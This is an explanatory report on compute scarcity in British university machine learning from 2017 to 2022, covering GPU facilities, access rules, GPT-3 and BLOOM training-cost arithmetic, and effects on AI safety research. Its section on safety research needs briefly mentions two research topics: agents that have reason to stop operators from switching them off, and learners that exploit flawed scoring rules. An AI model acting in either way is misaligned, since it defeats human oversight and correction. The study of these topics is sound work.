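# Compute Scarcity in British University Machine Learning Research Before 2023

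## The claim and the terms it uses

Between 2017 and 2022, machine learning researchers at British universities did much of their heavier computing on a few shared public machines, while companies such as OpenAI and Meta began to train single models on thousands of specialised chips. Compute means the processing power, memory and networking needed to train or run a model, and researchers call the gap in compute between companies and universities the compute divide. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), by a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, treated the divide as global. Researchers told the panel that Britain's relative lack of chips made it especially hard to hire and keep academics there.

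A more specific claim is that scarcity kept British academics from doing AI safety research on the largest models and pushed them toward small models and theory. AI safety research here means technical work on why AI systems behave in unintended or harmful ways and how to prevent it. A similar claim was already circulating before 2023. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, urged the panel to consider how best to support academic AI research, including research that scrutinises AI models. The panel noted that some academics depended on foreign or industrial partners for compute and wrote that this had "implications for oversight and safety", but gave no example. It also reported that the shortage was driving AI researchers out of universities and out of the country, but called its evidence for this anecdotal.

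### What a GPU does, and how to count it

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program combines with an input to produce an output. To train one, the program passes a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplication of large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result can be calculated independently, so the work runs far faster on a GPU, a chip originally designed for graphics that can do many simple calculations at once. Most British public GPU machines of the period used one of two NVIDIA models, the V100 (2017) or the A100 (2020).

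A large model does not fit in a single GPU's memory, and even if it did, training it would take years. Engineers therefore split the work across many GPUs, which have to exchange results at every step, so a hundred GPUs spread across ten departments cannot replace a hundred on one fast network. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, count the engineering skill needed to split the work as a cause of the divide alongside money, since doctoral students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams.

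Facilities share out machine time in GPU-hours: one GPU for one hour. Eight GPUs running for a week come to 1,344 GPU-hours. The size of a training run, on the other hand, is usually a count of FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The two are related by

FLOP = GPUs × seconds × peak speed × achieved fraction of peak

where the achieved fraction is the share of the chip's maximum speed that a real job gets. Suppose a GPU can do 100 trillion operations a second at best and a job reaches 30% of that. It does about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, and the eight GPUs do about 1.4 × 10^20 in their week. Two confusions are common here. The government review uses "flops" for operations per second, which is a speed and not a total. And a facility's utilisation figure describes how full its queue is, so a machine can be 90% busy with jobs that each reach a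 third of peak.

A frontier-scale model is one whose training compute is within about a factor of ten of the largest run of its time. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an average doubling time of six months for training compute since the early 2010s. On that trend the largest run, and with it the frontier threshold, grows tenfold in about twenty months and about a thousandfold in five years, which is roughly the working life of a public machine.

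Training a model from scratch takes far more compute than fine-tuning or running one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrow task. It takes about as much compute per word as the original training but uses far fewer words, perhaps a few million instead of hundreds of billions, which cuts the compute by a factor of tens of thousands. Running a model needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third as much compute per word as training. Both save much less memory than arithmetic. Running a very large model still requires holding all its weights in memory at once, and ordinary fine-tuning takes several times more memory than that. So a researcher could have plenty of GPU-hours for an experiment but too few connected GPUs to start it.

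### The tiers, and who paid

Public computing in Britain had four tiers, which N8 CIR, a computing partnership of northern English universities, describes as local, regional, national and international. Tier 3 was a university's own cluster, and the government's panel counted about 42 institutions that paid for one themselves. Tier 2 machines were regional or specialist. Tier 1 was the national service. Tier 0 consisted of the largest European machines, and British researchers could compete for time on them.

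Public money for Tiers 1 and 2 came mostly through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes government research funding, and particularly through its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). According to EPSRC (2022), six new Tier 2 centres replaced an earlier generation of regional centres in 2016.

None of this guaranteed GPUs. The main Tier 1 machine at the end of the period was ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, which, according to CAKE's *ARCHER 2*, a public guide to the service, has only ordinary processors (CPUs) and exists for large simulations. DiRAC, another Tier 1 facility, had some GPUs but served theoretical science. Some Tier 2 money went to hardware of little use for neural networks. *Isambard* (McIntosh-Smith, 2018) describes a £4.7 million Tier 2 machine in the west of England with more than 10,000 Arm cores, a processor design better known from mobile phones.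 Its main purpose was to test whether such chips could run the codes that dominated the national service. Eight of the top ten codes were in Fortran. That was a sensible test, but machines like this make the number of Tier 2 centres a poor guide to what a machine learning group could use.

Most academics paid nothing at the point of use but had to apply for computing time, and reviewers judged each project's technical feasibility and scientific merit. UKRI's *Access to high performance computing* (2021), for example, announced one call for time on ARCHER2 and the Tier 2 machines, open from 22 February to 30 April 2021 to any research within the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's remit. Machine learning proposals competed with those in chemistry and fluid dynamics. Academics who could not wait could spend grant money on a few GPUs for their department or rent from a commercial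 cloud provider, though some researchers told the government's panel that renting was prohibitively expensive.

The dividing line is 2023 because in March of that year the government published the panel's review, which recommended a national AI Research Resource of at least 3,000 top-grade accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). New public machines followed, so British academics' complaints of a shortage after that date concern a different supply.

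### What different safety research needs

Some safety research needs no GPUs. Proving a theorem about when a reward-maximising agent has reason to stop its operators from switching it off, for example, takes only a researcher's time. Work in toy environments needs a little hardware. A researcher might build a small simulated world with a flaw in its scoring rule and test whether a learning program finds and exploits it. A few GPUs are enough for this, and sometimes a laptop is.

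When researchers study a real language model, the kind of access they have is what matters. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classified 66 safety papers by what the researchers did to the models. For behavioural tests, where a researcher sends in many prompts and scores the replies, automated sampling of the model's outputs was generally enough. An API provides this by letting users send requests to a company's model without seeing its weights, and the company supplies the GPUs. Five of the 15 evaluation papers relied on an API alone. However, one doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that the bills mount up when an experiment needs enough samples for statistical significance.

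Interpretability, the study of a model's internals, is more demanding because the researcher has to read the weights and intermediate values, and often change them to see what breaks. The researcher must therefore have built the model or use an open-weight one, which RUSI (2026), a London security think tank, defines as a model whose weights anyone can download, run, fine-tune or inspect. None of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample relied on an API alone. Most of the field worked on toy models, some with a single layer, and the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed attributed this to methods too immature to apply to the largest models. This complicates the scarcity claim, because the use of a tiny model in a British interpretability paper doesn't show whether the author lacked GPUs or a technique that would scale.

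Experiments on training require training runs. Fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating a model's original training, and nearly three-quarters of the 19 alignment papers in the sample involved it (alignment here means attempts to make a model behave as its users want). None of the 19 relied on an API alone. Other experiments change something in the original training, such as the data, and repeat the whole run to see what difference it makes. If a company or consortium releases a set of models that differ in the right way, academics can study those models instead. Otherwise they have to pay for every run themselves.

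Bucknall and Trager built their sample outwards from the publications of five AI companies and laboratories, and only 18 of the 66 papers came from academic teams. Their counts are good evidence of what each kind of work requires, but nearly useless for estimating how many British academics did each kind. Their categories do not include proofs.

### Five links

The claim about British safety research consists of five separate claims. If one of them is false, the strong version fails, but possibly only for one kind of research. For example, scarcity could have ruled out training experiments while barely affecting behavioural tests.

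1. British public machines were small. Facility records bear on this: how many GPUs, of which generation, from what date, and how many a single project could hold at once. The government's panel put the national stock at fewer than 1,000 A100s. A national total says little about what one group could get, and the second figure is the one that limits an experiment.

2. Large models needed far more than those machines could give. Here the evidence is calculation. From a model's size and the amount of training data one can estimate the FLOP, convert it to GPU-hours, and set the answer beside a realistic allocation. Training, fine-tuning and running need separate sums. A calculation can show that a project was out of reach, but it cannot show that anybody in Britain wanted to attempt it.

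3. Other routes to large models were closed. This looks doubtful from the start, at least as a general statement. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B both came with access programmes for academics. There were also company collaborators, foreign supercomputers and commercial clouds. The evidence consists of release dates and access terms, together with case reports of papers that British academics did manage to write. Open weights are only a partial answer, because somebody still has to run them. One academic whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed found the largest open models too costly and complicated to fine-tune, which brings the argument back to the size of the machines.

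4. Researchers changed topic because of the shortage. Most of the difficulty is in the word "because". Testimony bears on it directly, and seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees, all of them mainly academics, said that access to models often decided which projects they took on. But they were talking largely about permission. A company that keeps its weights secret blocks a university with 10,000 GPUs just as firmly as one with ten, so some of what looks like compute scarcity may have been corporate secrecy. Publication data cover far more people and can show academics becoming rarer in fields as those fields grow hungrier for compute. They contain no motives, however, and Besiroglu and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for part of the pattern: academics have more varied interests, and small gains in a well-explored area are worth more to a company than to someone looking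 for a new idea. A theorist who always preferred theorems was not displaced by anything.

5. Safety research suffered in particular. The shortage may simply have hurt all machine learning, with safety as one field among many. There is a decent argument that safety had more to lose. Some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, so a researcher who studies worrying versions of them has no small substitute, and Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are well placed to criticise models which their makers have reasons to praise. There is also a decent argument that it had less to lose, since proofs, toy environments and many behavioural tests needed few GPUs or none. Case reports help with the detail, although they over-represent success, because a project that nobody started leaves no paper behind. Comparisons carry more weight here: with other branches of British machine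 learning, with safety researchers in countries that had more GPUs, and with Britain itself once the new machines arrived.

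## Facility records: the GPUs British universities could use, 2017 to 2022

Hardware lists are the main evidence on whether British public machines were small. Funders and host universities published what they bought, often down to the memory on each chip, but much less about how they divided the time. Their figures sometimes conflict. The table lists the main GPU systems in rough order of arrival. It is based mostly on the 2021 and 2022 editions of EPSRC's *Service Specification*, the research council's guide for people applying for machine time, with corrections from the operators' own documents. A dash means that these sources give no figure.

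| Machine | In service | GPUs | Cost | Owner or host | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADE | 2017 to 2021 | 176 (P100, later V100) | £3m | University of Oxford, at the Hartree Centre | Machine learning and molecular dynamics groups |
| Wilkes2 | to February 2022 | 360 P100 | – | University of Cambridge | Any EPSRC field; Cambridge staff; industry |
| Cirrus (GPU part) | from about 2021 | 144 V100 | – | University of Edinburgh | Any EPSRC field |
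| Bede | from about 2021 | 128 V100 | – | Durham University, for the N8 universities | Any field, if the code used the machine's special features |
| Kelvin-2 | from about 2021 | 32 V100 | – | Queen's University Belfast | Priority fields such as neuroscience and chemistry, then others |
| JADE 2 | from about 2021 | 504 V100 | £5m | University of Oxford, at the Hartree Centre | About 20 universities and the Alan Turing Institute |
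| Baskerville | from July 2021 | 184 A100, later 208 | £4m | University of Birmingham | Birmingham and its partners; national calls |
| Tursa | from 2021 | 456 A100 | – | DiRAC, at Edinburgh | Theoretical physicists, mainly |
| Wilkes3 | from October 2021 | 320 A100 | – | University of Cambridge | Cambridge staff; DiRAC physicists; national calls |
| Sulis | by 2022 | 90 A100 | – | University of Warwick | Any EPSRC field, preferably many small jobs |
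| Young (GPU part) | by July 2022 | 48 A100 | – | University College London | Materials and molecular modelling |
| Cambridge-1 | by 2022 | – | – | NVIDIA | Selected healthcare and life science partners |

Before JADE 2 and the other V100 machines arrived, a machine learning group without its own GPUs could use the first JADE or a share of Wilkes2's P100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2016. According to the JADE user guide, JADE was the only Tier 2 centre designed for machine learning. This national machine had 22 servers in 2018 and 2019, when language models began to grow quickly. British academics got their first large public batch of A100s in July 2021, when Baskerville opened.

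A single experiment could not make good use of all 176 GPUs in the first JADE. Each of its servers was an NVIDIA DGX-1, which held eight GPUs joined by NVLink, a fast direct connection between chips. EPSRC told applicants that the network ran to the file storage, that the machine was "not really designed for heavy node-to-node communication", and that ideal problems would fit within one node, meaning a single server. Researchers training a neural network on JADE could therefore count on eight GPUs working well together and not many more.

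### Conflicting figures

Sources disagree about which GPUs the first JADE had. The University of Oxford's *£3m awarded to Oxford-led consortium for national computing facility* describes a plan for eight P100s in each server, and Data Center Dynamics' *UK universities get JADE supercomputer to be supplied as a service* gives a total of 176 P100s. The Hartree Centre, a publicly funded computing centre near Warrington that received and hosted the machine, also described P100s, as did the operators in an early JADE user guide. The machine's 2017 entry in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, lists P100s too. But EPSRC's 2021 guide lists V100s with 16 GB of memory each, and the University of Sheffield's *JADE (Tier 2 GPU cluster)*, written for that university's own users, also lists V100s.

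Both accounts can be right, since JADE most likely opened with P100s that the operators replaced with V100s before December 2020, the date of the first version of EPSRC's guide. EPSRC called the servers DGX-1V, the name of the V100 version. Sheffield's page repeats the Hartree Centre's sentence about eight of the "newest" NVIDIA chips almost word for word but changes P100 to V100, which looks like a deliberate correction. None of these documents dates the replacement, so a paper that reports using JADE in 2018 doesn't by itself show which chip was used. JADE had 176 GPUs in either case.

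The University of Birmingham's *The Launch of Baskerville* (2021) gives 184 GPUs, which agrees with the university's original announcement of 46 servers with four A100s each. EPSRC printed 186 in both editions of its guide, apparently by mistake. The government's panel counted 208, which matches the 52 servers listed in *How to use Baskerville Portal* (Wong, 2023), a talk given in March 2023. Six of the 52 had the larger 80 GB version of the A100. The university had therefore added six servers since the launch, and by March 2025 it had 57 servers and 228 GPUs (Baskerville, 2025). The right number for work done in 2021 is 184, and for 2022 it depends on the month the extra servers came into use.

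There are smaller discrepancies in the records for JADE 2 and Tursa. The University of Oxford (2020) reported an award of £5.5 million for JADE 2, but the figure usually quoted is £5 million, the value of its four-year contract with the supplier, Atos. Data Centre Solutions' *NVIDIA powers University of Edinburgh supercomputer*, published before Tursa was built, listed 448 GPUs, but 456 were installed.

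EPSRC's lists were also out of date. In July 2022 the council was still offering national applicants 488,000 GPU-hours on Wilkes2's P100s, although those chips were due to retire on 28 February 2022, according to the University of Cambridge's *CSD3 Upgrade October 2021*. The July edition of its guide also described the first JADE, which Sheffield records as closed in September 2021. The operators presumably moved successful applicants to newer chips, but anyone who used the guide to plan an experiment would have been relying on machines that no longer ran.

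Isambard is the facility name most likely to mislead, because the later Isambard-AI was a large GPU machine. Isambard 1, in the west of England, and its successor, Isambard 2, were Arm test machines. EPSRC listed Isambard 2 with 332 servers, 21,248 Arm cores and no GPUs. The project also had a small cabinet of other processors for comparison with the Arm chips. It seems to have held about a dozen GPUs, though that number is unconfirmed, and EPSRC did not offer them to applicants. EPSRC assured applicants that most users would not notice they were on an Arm system. That may well have been true for fluid dynamics codes. Neural networks would have run too, but only at the speed of an ordinary processor.

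### Counting the A100s

The government's panel reached its figure of "fewer than 1,000" A100s by adding 456 in Tursa, 320 in Wilkes3 and 208 in Baskerville, a total of 984. Operators' records support each number. *DiRAC*, from EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that hosts Tursa, lists 114 servers with four 40 GB A100s each, or 456 in total. It also lists 64 servers with 80 GB chips, which match the 256 GPUs that the panel expected Tursa to gain in 2023. In insideHPC's *Dell Technologies Interview* (2022), the Cambridge team described 80 units of four GPUs, which make up Wilkes3's 320. Baskerville's 52 servers account for the remaining 208.

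The figure of 984 is somewhat low as a count of the A100s in the country. It leaves out Sulis, which had 30 servers with three A100s each, and Young, which had six servers with eight each. Including them brings the total to 1,122. SHAREing's *AccelerateAI*, an entry in a directory of British research computers, lists 48 more at Swansea University for machine learning in Wales, but it gives no installation date, so they may have arrived after the panel finished counting. The figure of 984 also leaves out any A100s that universities had bought for their own clusters.

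984 is much too high a count of the GPUs a machine learning group could use. Nearly half of them were in Tursa, which SHAREing describes as built for lattice quantum field theory, a way of calculating the behaviour of subatomic particles on a grid of points in space and time. DiRAC's *Extreme Scaling* lists the programs that the designers used to test the machine, and the main ones come from particle physics. In *Co-design of HPC services* (Wilkinson, 2022), DiRAC's director said the machine was for large simulations of the same kind. The panel did credit DiRAC with GPUs for developing AI, and a physicist who used neural networks could make a case for time there, but a computer scientist who wanted to study why language models give false answers had no obvious way to get access.

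That leaves 528, but physicists were also allocated time on Wilkes3. ITPro's *Dell, Nvidia win supercomputing contract with top UK universities* reported that Cambridge's A100 servers came as part of a deal with DiRAC, and the University of Cambridge moved DiRAC's GPU allocations onto them in October 2021. DiRAC's share is not on record, but the division of Wilkes3's predecessor, Wilkes2, gives some idea of what was left for everyone else. EPSRC had paid for 200 of Wilkes2's 360 GPUs and reserved 65% of those for national applicants, 15% for Cambridge's own EPSRC-funded researchers and 20% for industry. If Cambridge divided Wilkes3 the same way, national applicants had about 116 of its 320 GPUs. They could also get up to 40% of Baskerville, or 83 GPUs, and 25% of Sulis, or about 22.

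On these assumptions, a British academic outside Cambridge, Birmingham and Warwick was competing for around 220 A100s, less than a quarter of the panel's total, with everyone else in the country who wanted GPUs, including those simulating molecules or air flow. This rough estimate is probably too high, because DiRAC's share of Wilkes3 came out of the same 320 GPUs. Researchers at the host universities had better access, since each host kept part of its machine for itself and its partners. Baskerville's partners included the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, so its researchers had a route to GPUs that most universities lacked.

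So the older V100s mattered more than the A100s to most machine learning groups. JADE 2 had 504 of the 808 V100s among the newer machines in the table. insideHPC's *Oxford, Atos in Deal for Nvidia 63-Node DGX System* (2020) reported that JADE 2 would serve more than 20 universities and the Turing Institute. Each of its 63 servers held eight V100s. University of Sheffield's *JADE II (Tier 2 GPU cluster)* lists 32 GB of memory for each V100, so each server had 256 GB of GPU memory, twice as much as a server in the first JADE.

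### Getting time, and how much at once

There were two main ways to get time on these machines. For most of them, academics applied through national calls, which according to Cirrus usually opened twice a year and supported projects of up to 12 months. The 2021 application consisted of seven pages of argument, one of them on the team's expertise and track record, plus a one-page work plan and a technical assessment. Asking for a track record is reasonable when several hundred thousand GPU-hours are at stake, but it did not help people entering a new field such as AI safety. Projects on Baskerville and Sulis typically ran for six months, so a group whose first experiment failed might have to apply again before it had learned much.

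Access to JADE was much less formal. EPSRC told machine learning researchers to contact the operators directly and agree a suitable amount of time. According to JADE's *Information for PIs and Project Managers*, the project leader first needed an approved proposal, then an account, and could then add members to groups. A manual check of each person could take up to 24 hours. A doctoral student at a member university could probably start running jobs within days of the project's approval.

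Facilities limited how many GPUs a user could use and how long a job could run. The next table lists these limits, the share of each machine open to national applicants, and the use that operators reported. Some of the limits come from later documents, such as Baskerville's, which is a 2025 rule published by UKRI. Cambridge called its own limits provisional. The figures for 2022 may therefore have differed.

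| Machine | Most GPUs at once | Longest job | Open to national applicants | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADE 2 | 8 per job, 5 such jobs per user | 24 hours; 6 days on one GPU | By direct application | About 85% |
| Wilkes3 | 64 per user; 32 at the lowest service level | 36 hours; 12 at the lowest level | – | Fully allocated six months ahead (whole Cambridge service) |
| Baskerville | 32 per job | – | Up to 40% | 82% on average in 2022, peak 96% |
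| Sulis | 30 per user | 48 hours | 25%; typical request 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | – |
| Bede | – | – | 38%; suggested request about 20,000 GPU-hours | – |
| Kelvin-2 | 4 per job | – | 12 GPUs | – |
| Cirrus | – | – | 70% | – |

The time limits were more an inconvenience than a barrier. A week-long training run could save its state to disk every few hours, stop when its time was up and restart from the saved copy, though it had to queue each time. The limit on connected GPUs was harder to get round. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ampere GPU Nodes*, one user could hold at most 64 GPUs on Wilkes3, and no other machine for which a limit survives allowed more in a single job. A job that used all 64 for the full 36 hours would take 2,304 GPU-hours, which would cost about £1,270 at the £0.55 per GPU-hour that Cambridge charged from November 2021. A modest research grant could cover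 that, so for researchers with a grant, the queue at Cambridge was a bigger problem than the price.

JADE 2's queues were designed for even smaller jobs. *The Slurm Scheduler*, JADE's guide to its queueing software, lists 30 servers for jobs that fill all eight GPUs of a server, 30 for single-GPU jobs and three for testing. A user could run five of the eight-GPU jobs at once, so six users at their limit would fill the 30 servers set aside for them. A sample listing in the guide shows one job spread over four servers, so the operators may have allowed up to 32 GPUs in some cases. The division is consistent with the claim that British machines steered people towards small models, but the operators may have divided the servers that way because their users, many of them doctoral students, were already asking for single GPUs.

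Restrictions on some of the other machines made them even less suitable for large models. In 2021 EPSRC advertised Sulis for projects made of many small calculations running side by side, and said users could split its A100s into several smaller virtual GPUs. Training a large model usually requires combining GPUs instead. EPSRC expected to allocate 150,000 GPU-hours on Sulis nationally in the year from December 2022, enough for three to 30 projects of typical size. Bede used IBM Power processors instead of the usual Intel or AMD ones, and applicants had to show that they needed its unusual features, such as memory shared between processor and GPU.

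The largest awards with a guide figure were on Wilkes2, where successful projects had received between 50,000 and 200,000 GPU-hours. An award of 200,000 GPU-hours is equivalent to running about 23 of the older P100 GPUs for a year.

The figures for reported use mostly come from facility directors, who told the government's panel that their systems were at capacity or oversubscribed. The numbers are plausible, although directors have an interest in getting bigger machines. Jobs of different sizes never pack perfectly onto a set of servers, and the panel treated anything over 80% as close to full. JADE had reached its own target of 80% of the available academic time, and DiRAC reported being 120% oversubscribed. Demand therefore at least matched supply. It is harder to tell how far demand exceeded supply, because the length of a queue depends partly on how many people think it is worth joining.

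### One user's share of JADE 2

The best evidence on what an ordinary machine learning researcher could expect comes from the leader of the JADE project. Armour (2023), in *JADE Day 2023*, gave the machine's size, its typical utilisation, its number of users and the division of its time. EPSRC had paid for the hardware, and 20% of machine time went to the Hartree Centre, to use or to sell to commercial customers to cover the running costs. That arrangement kept the cost of joining low for the universities. The share then works out as follows:

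- 504 GPUs × 8,760 hours in a year = 4.42 million GPU-hours
- less the Hartree Centre's 20% = 3.53 million
- at about 85% use = 3.0 million
- divided among 500 active users = about 6,000 each

Armour's own total of over 3 million GPU-hours a year agrees with the third line. Six thousand GPU-hours per user is equivalent to running 0.7 of a GPU all year, or one eight-GPU server for a month. The true average was a little lower because there were "over 500" active users, and it kept falling. JADE (2024) reported over 600 users with the same 3 million hours, or about 5,000 each.

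Individual use could differ widely from this average. Somebody who kept one eight-GPU server busy all year, as the queue limits permitted, would use 70,000 GPU-hours, as much as about a dozen average users. Many of the active users probably ran only a few small jobs. A group of five who pooled average shares would have had 30,000 GPU-hours, well within the range of a typical Sulis project. But most people could not have been heavy users at once, because the academic share of the machine was too small to give each of the 500 a single GPU permanently.

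Armour also reported that the machine had supported 65 articles, 97 doctoral students and 20 EPSRC-funded grants worth £68.2 million in total. The article count is surely too low. A single year's 3 million GPU-hours would come to 46,000 per article, or five GPUs running all year, which is a lot for projects largely run by students. Armour asked users to report their publications, and evidently many had not.

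The grants give a rough idea of the subjects. At least six of the 20 concern medical imaging or other medical engineering, and others cover robots, sound, face matching and broadcasting. None has AI safety in its title, although one is for "robust, transparent and efficient AI" and another for an interpretable vision system. The list was incomplete and a student could study safety on a grant with any title, so this is only weak evidence that safety work was at most a small part of what JADE 2 was running.

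### University clusters, cloud credits and Cambridge-1

Many academics never applied for Tier 2 time because their university or department had GPUs. The panel published no count of the GPUs in these Tier 3 clusters, and their quality surely varied a great deal. A researcher at a rich university may have had more hours on a departmental server than the JADE average, without having to apply and while queuing only with colleagues. These clusters probably supplied much of the machine time for small British experiments. They are unlikely to have helped much with very large ones, because several hundred connected GPUs would have been one of the largest academic systems in the country.

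Commercial clouds filled some of the gap. Researchers told the panel that they rented GPUs when public machines were unavailable or had too few accelerators. Facility directors also reported having to buy cloud credits, which are prepaid time on a company's servers, for researchers, as the Alan Turing Institute did for those working on AI. The panel gave no amounts, so it is unclear how much the credits added to the national supply. It warned that commercial clouds could be unsuitable for work that needed fast networks between GPUs or moved large datasets, and training a large model usually involves both.

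NVIDIA owned Cambridge-1 and opened it without charge to some university and NHS researchers, mostly for healthcare and the life sciences. The panel did not include it in the 984, on the grounds that access to such arrangements was "ad hoc, preferential" and that public research could not depend on them in the long term. This omission may understate Cambridge-1's value to machine learning in general, since a medical imaging group with the right partners could do work there that it could not have done on JADE. The omission hardly mattered for AI safety, because nobody was offering the machine for that purpose.

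### Gaps in the records

Facility records are reliable on hardware because it was paid for and more than one party recorded what arrived. They are much less informative about demand. EPSRC published the sizes of successful applications for some machines, but not how many applications it rejected or how many projects it reduced. No operator published its GPU-hours by research topic, so there is no figure for how much time on any of these machines went to AI safety. Researchers' complaints fill some of these gaps, but they have the usual weaknesses of testimony.

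The largest gap in the records is the projects that nobody proposed. Academics had to believe an experiment was feasible before spending a week on a seven-page application, and EPSRC's guides hinted at what was. For Wilkes2, EPSRC printed the range of past awards, 50,000 to 200,000 hours, and noted that this was "not a restriction", but most people who see that range will not ask for two million. For JADE, the advice was to bring problems that fit on eight GPUs. A researcher who read that advice may have given up a plan to study a much larger model, or may never have had one, and the queue logs would look the same in either case.

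## Calculations: what training and studying large models required

EPSRC's advice to keep JADE problems within eight GPUs would have cost nobody much if eight GPUs, or even the whole machine, could train a large model. Arithmetic can settle that, because the companies published most of the numbers. Rearranged to give time, the formula that relates FLOP to GPUs is

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed × achieved fraction of peak)

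*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions of openly shared models, uses the same formula but gives the A100's theoretical peak of 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) as the chip's sustained throughput. Real jobs run at half that speed or less, so most of the uncertainty in these calculations comes from the fraction of the peak that a job achieves.

### GPT-3 on JADE 2

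OpenAI explained how it counted GPT-3's training compute in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network. Working backwards to find the errors takes about twice as many operations, which brings the count to six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total is 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. This leaves out the attention operation, which OpenAI said typically adds less than 10%.

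JADE 2 had 504 V100s connected through NVLink. NVIDIA lists a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s for that version of the V100. At 30% of peak, the whole machine does 504 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 1.89 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, training GPT-3 would take 16.6 million seconds, or 192 days, with no other user on the machine. At 15% of peak, it would take 385 days.

The true figure probably lies between the two. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that OpenAI measured 24.6 teraFLOP/s per V100 for GPT-3, which is 20% of peak. At that speed, JADE 2 would have needed about 290 days to train GPT-3. The paper also reports that the original run took 14.8 days on 10,000 GPUs. That duration matches the formula exactly, so it may have been calculated from the measured speed instead of taken from a log.

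Even 20% may be too high for JADE 2. Its servers were DGX-MAX-Q machines, and NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 PCIe GPU Accelerator*, a brief on another version of the chip, describes Max-Q as a lower power limit that gets the most work per watt. Chips in that mode would probably not have reached 125 teraFLOP/s.

Estimates of training time are much lower if they ignore the fraction of peak speed that GPUs achieve in practice. *Carbontracker* (2020) divided GPT-3's total training computation by the full peak speed of the fastest V100 and got about 28,000 GPU-days. OpenAI's measured speed implies 148,000. On JADE 2, the first estimate gives 55 days, which a determined group might have argued for, and the second gives most of a year.

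The next table repeats the calculation for other models. The FLOP figures for the first four, which include two of the smaller models that OpenAI trained alongside GPT-3, come from OpenAI's paper. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, as 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's. Multiplying six operations per parameter per token by PaLM's 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens gives the same number.

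| Model | Training FLOP | All of JADE 2, 30% of peak | 20% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 5.3 × 10^20 | 8 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.5 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 192 days | 288 days | 385 days |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 6.4 years | 8.5 years |

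A public machine lasts about five years, so JADE 2 could finish training PaLM before retirement only under the most favourable assumption. PaLM also raised the threshold for a frontier-scale model to about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 2022. Training a model just over that threshold would have taken a British group about 230 days on all of JADE 2.

JADE 2 did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3. The first JADE had 176 GPUs, and if all of them were V100s by then, training GPT-3 on it would have taken more than two years.

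### Checking the method against recorded runs

Two academic projects trained models of GPT-3's size on A100s and published enough detail to test the formula. One produced BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international group trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the run used 384 A100s and 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The model was trained on 366 billion tokens, so six operations per parameter per token gives 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% of peak, the formula predicts 1.15 million GPU-hours, which is 6% too high but good for a method this crude. The GPUs reached half of peak in their fastest configuration, but their average over the whole run works out at about 32%.

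*BLOOM* reports that the run took about 3.5 months, while the UK government's panel says four. Dividing the GPU-hours by 384 GPUs gives 118 days. Including the 32 GPUs in the team's four spare servers gives 108 days, or 3.5 months, so the GPU-hour total probably counts the spares.

The same GPU-hours would have filled all 208 A100s on Britain's Baskerville for just over seven months (217 days), or eight months with the 184 it had at launch. This estimate is more reliable than the GPT-3 one because it doesn't require assuming what fraction of peak speed the chips achieved, as long as Baskerville's ran as efficiently as Jean Zay's. It is optimistic, though, because most of Baskerville's A100s had 40 GB of memory and Jean Zay's had 80 GB. With less memory per chip, engineers have to split the model more finely and the chips spend more time exchanging results.

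The other project was GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model in English and Chinese from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported in *GLM-130B* that they had access to 768 A100s for 60 days and trained the model from 6 May to 3 July 2022. The government's panel described this as more than two months, which is slightly too long. Using 768 GPUs for 60 days comes to 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 222 days on 208 Baskerville GPUs. The formula predicts 0.93 million GPU-hours. The actual figure was higher because, although the GPUs reached 32.5% of peak while the model was training, crashes and restarts lowered the average over the 60 days to about 25%.

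These runs suggest that 30% is fair for A100s and 20% is better for V100s. The remaining sums use those two figures.

### The company clusters

The panel compared British machines with the 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI used on Microsoft's cloud in 2020 and the 21,400 A100s that Meta used in 2022, some of them also on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI had about 20 times as many V100s as JADE 2 had when it opened in 2021. Meta's A100s had a combined peak speed about 106 times JADE 2's, and could in principle have completed the GPU-hours used to train BLOOM in a little over two days.

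These are company totals, though, and a single training run used only part of one. *OPT* (2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, its counterpart to GPT-3, on 992 A100s. That was under 5% of what the panel said Meta had, leaving over 20,000 GPUs for the rest of the company. The 984 A100s that the panel counted in Britain were roughly enough for one such run, but they were spread across three sites and physicists held nearly half of them.

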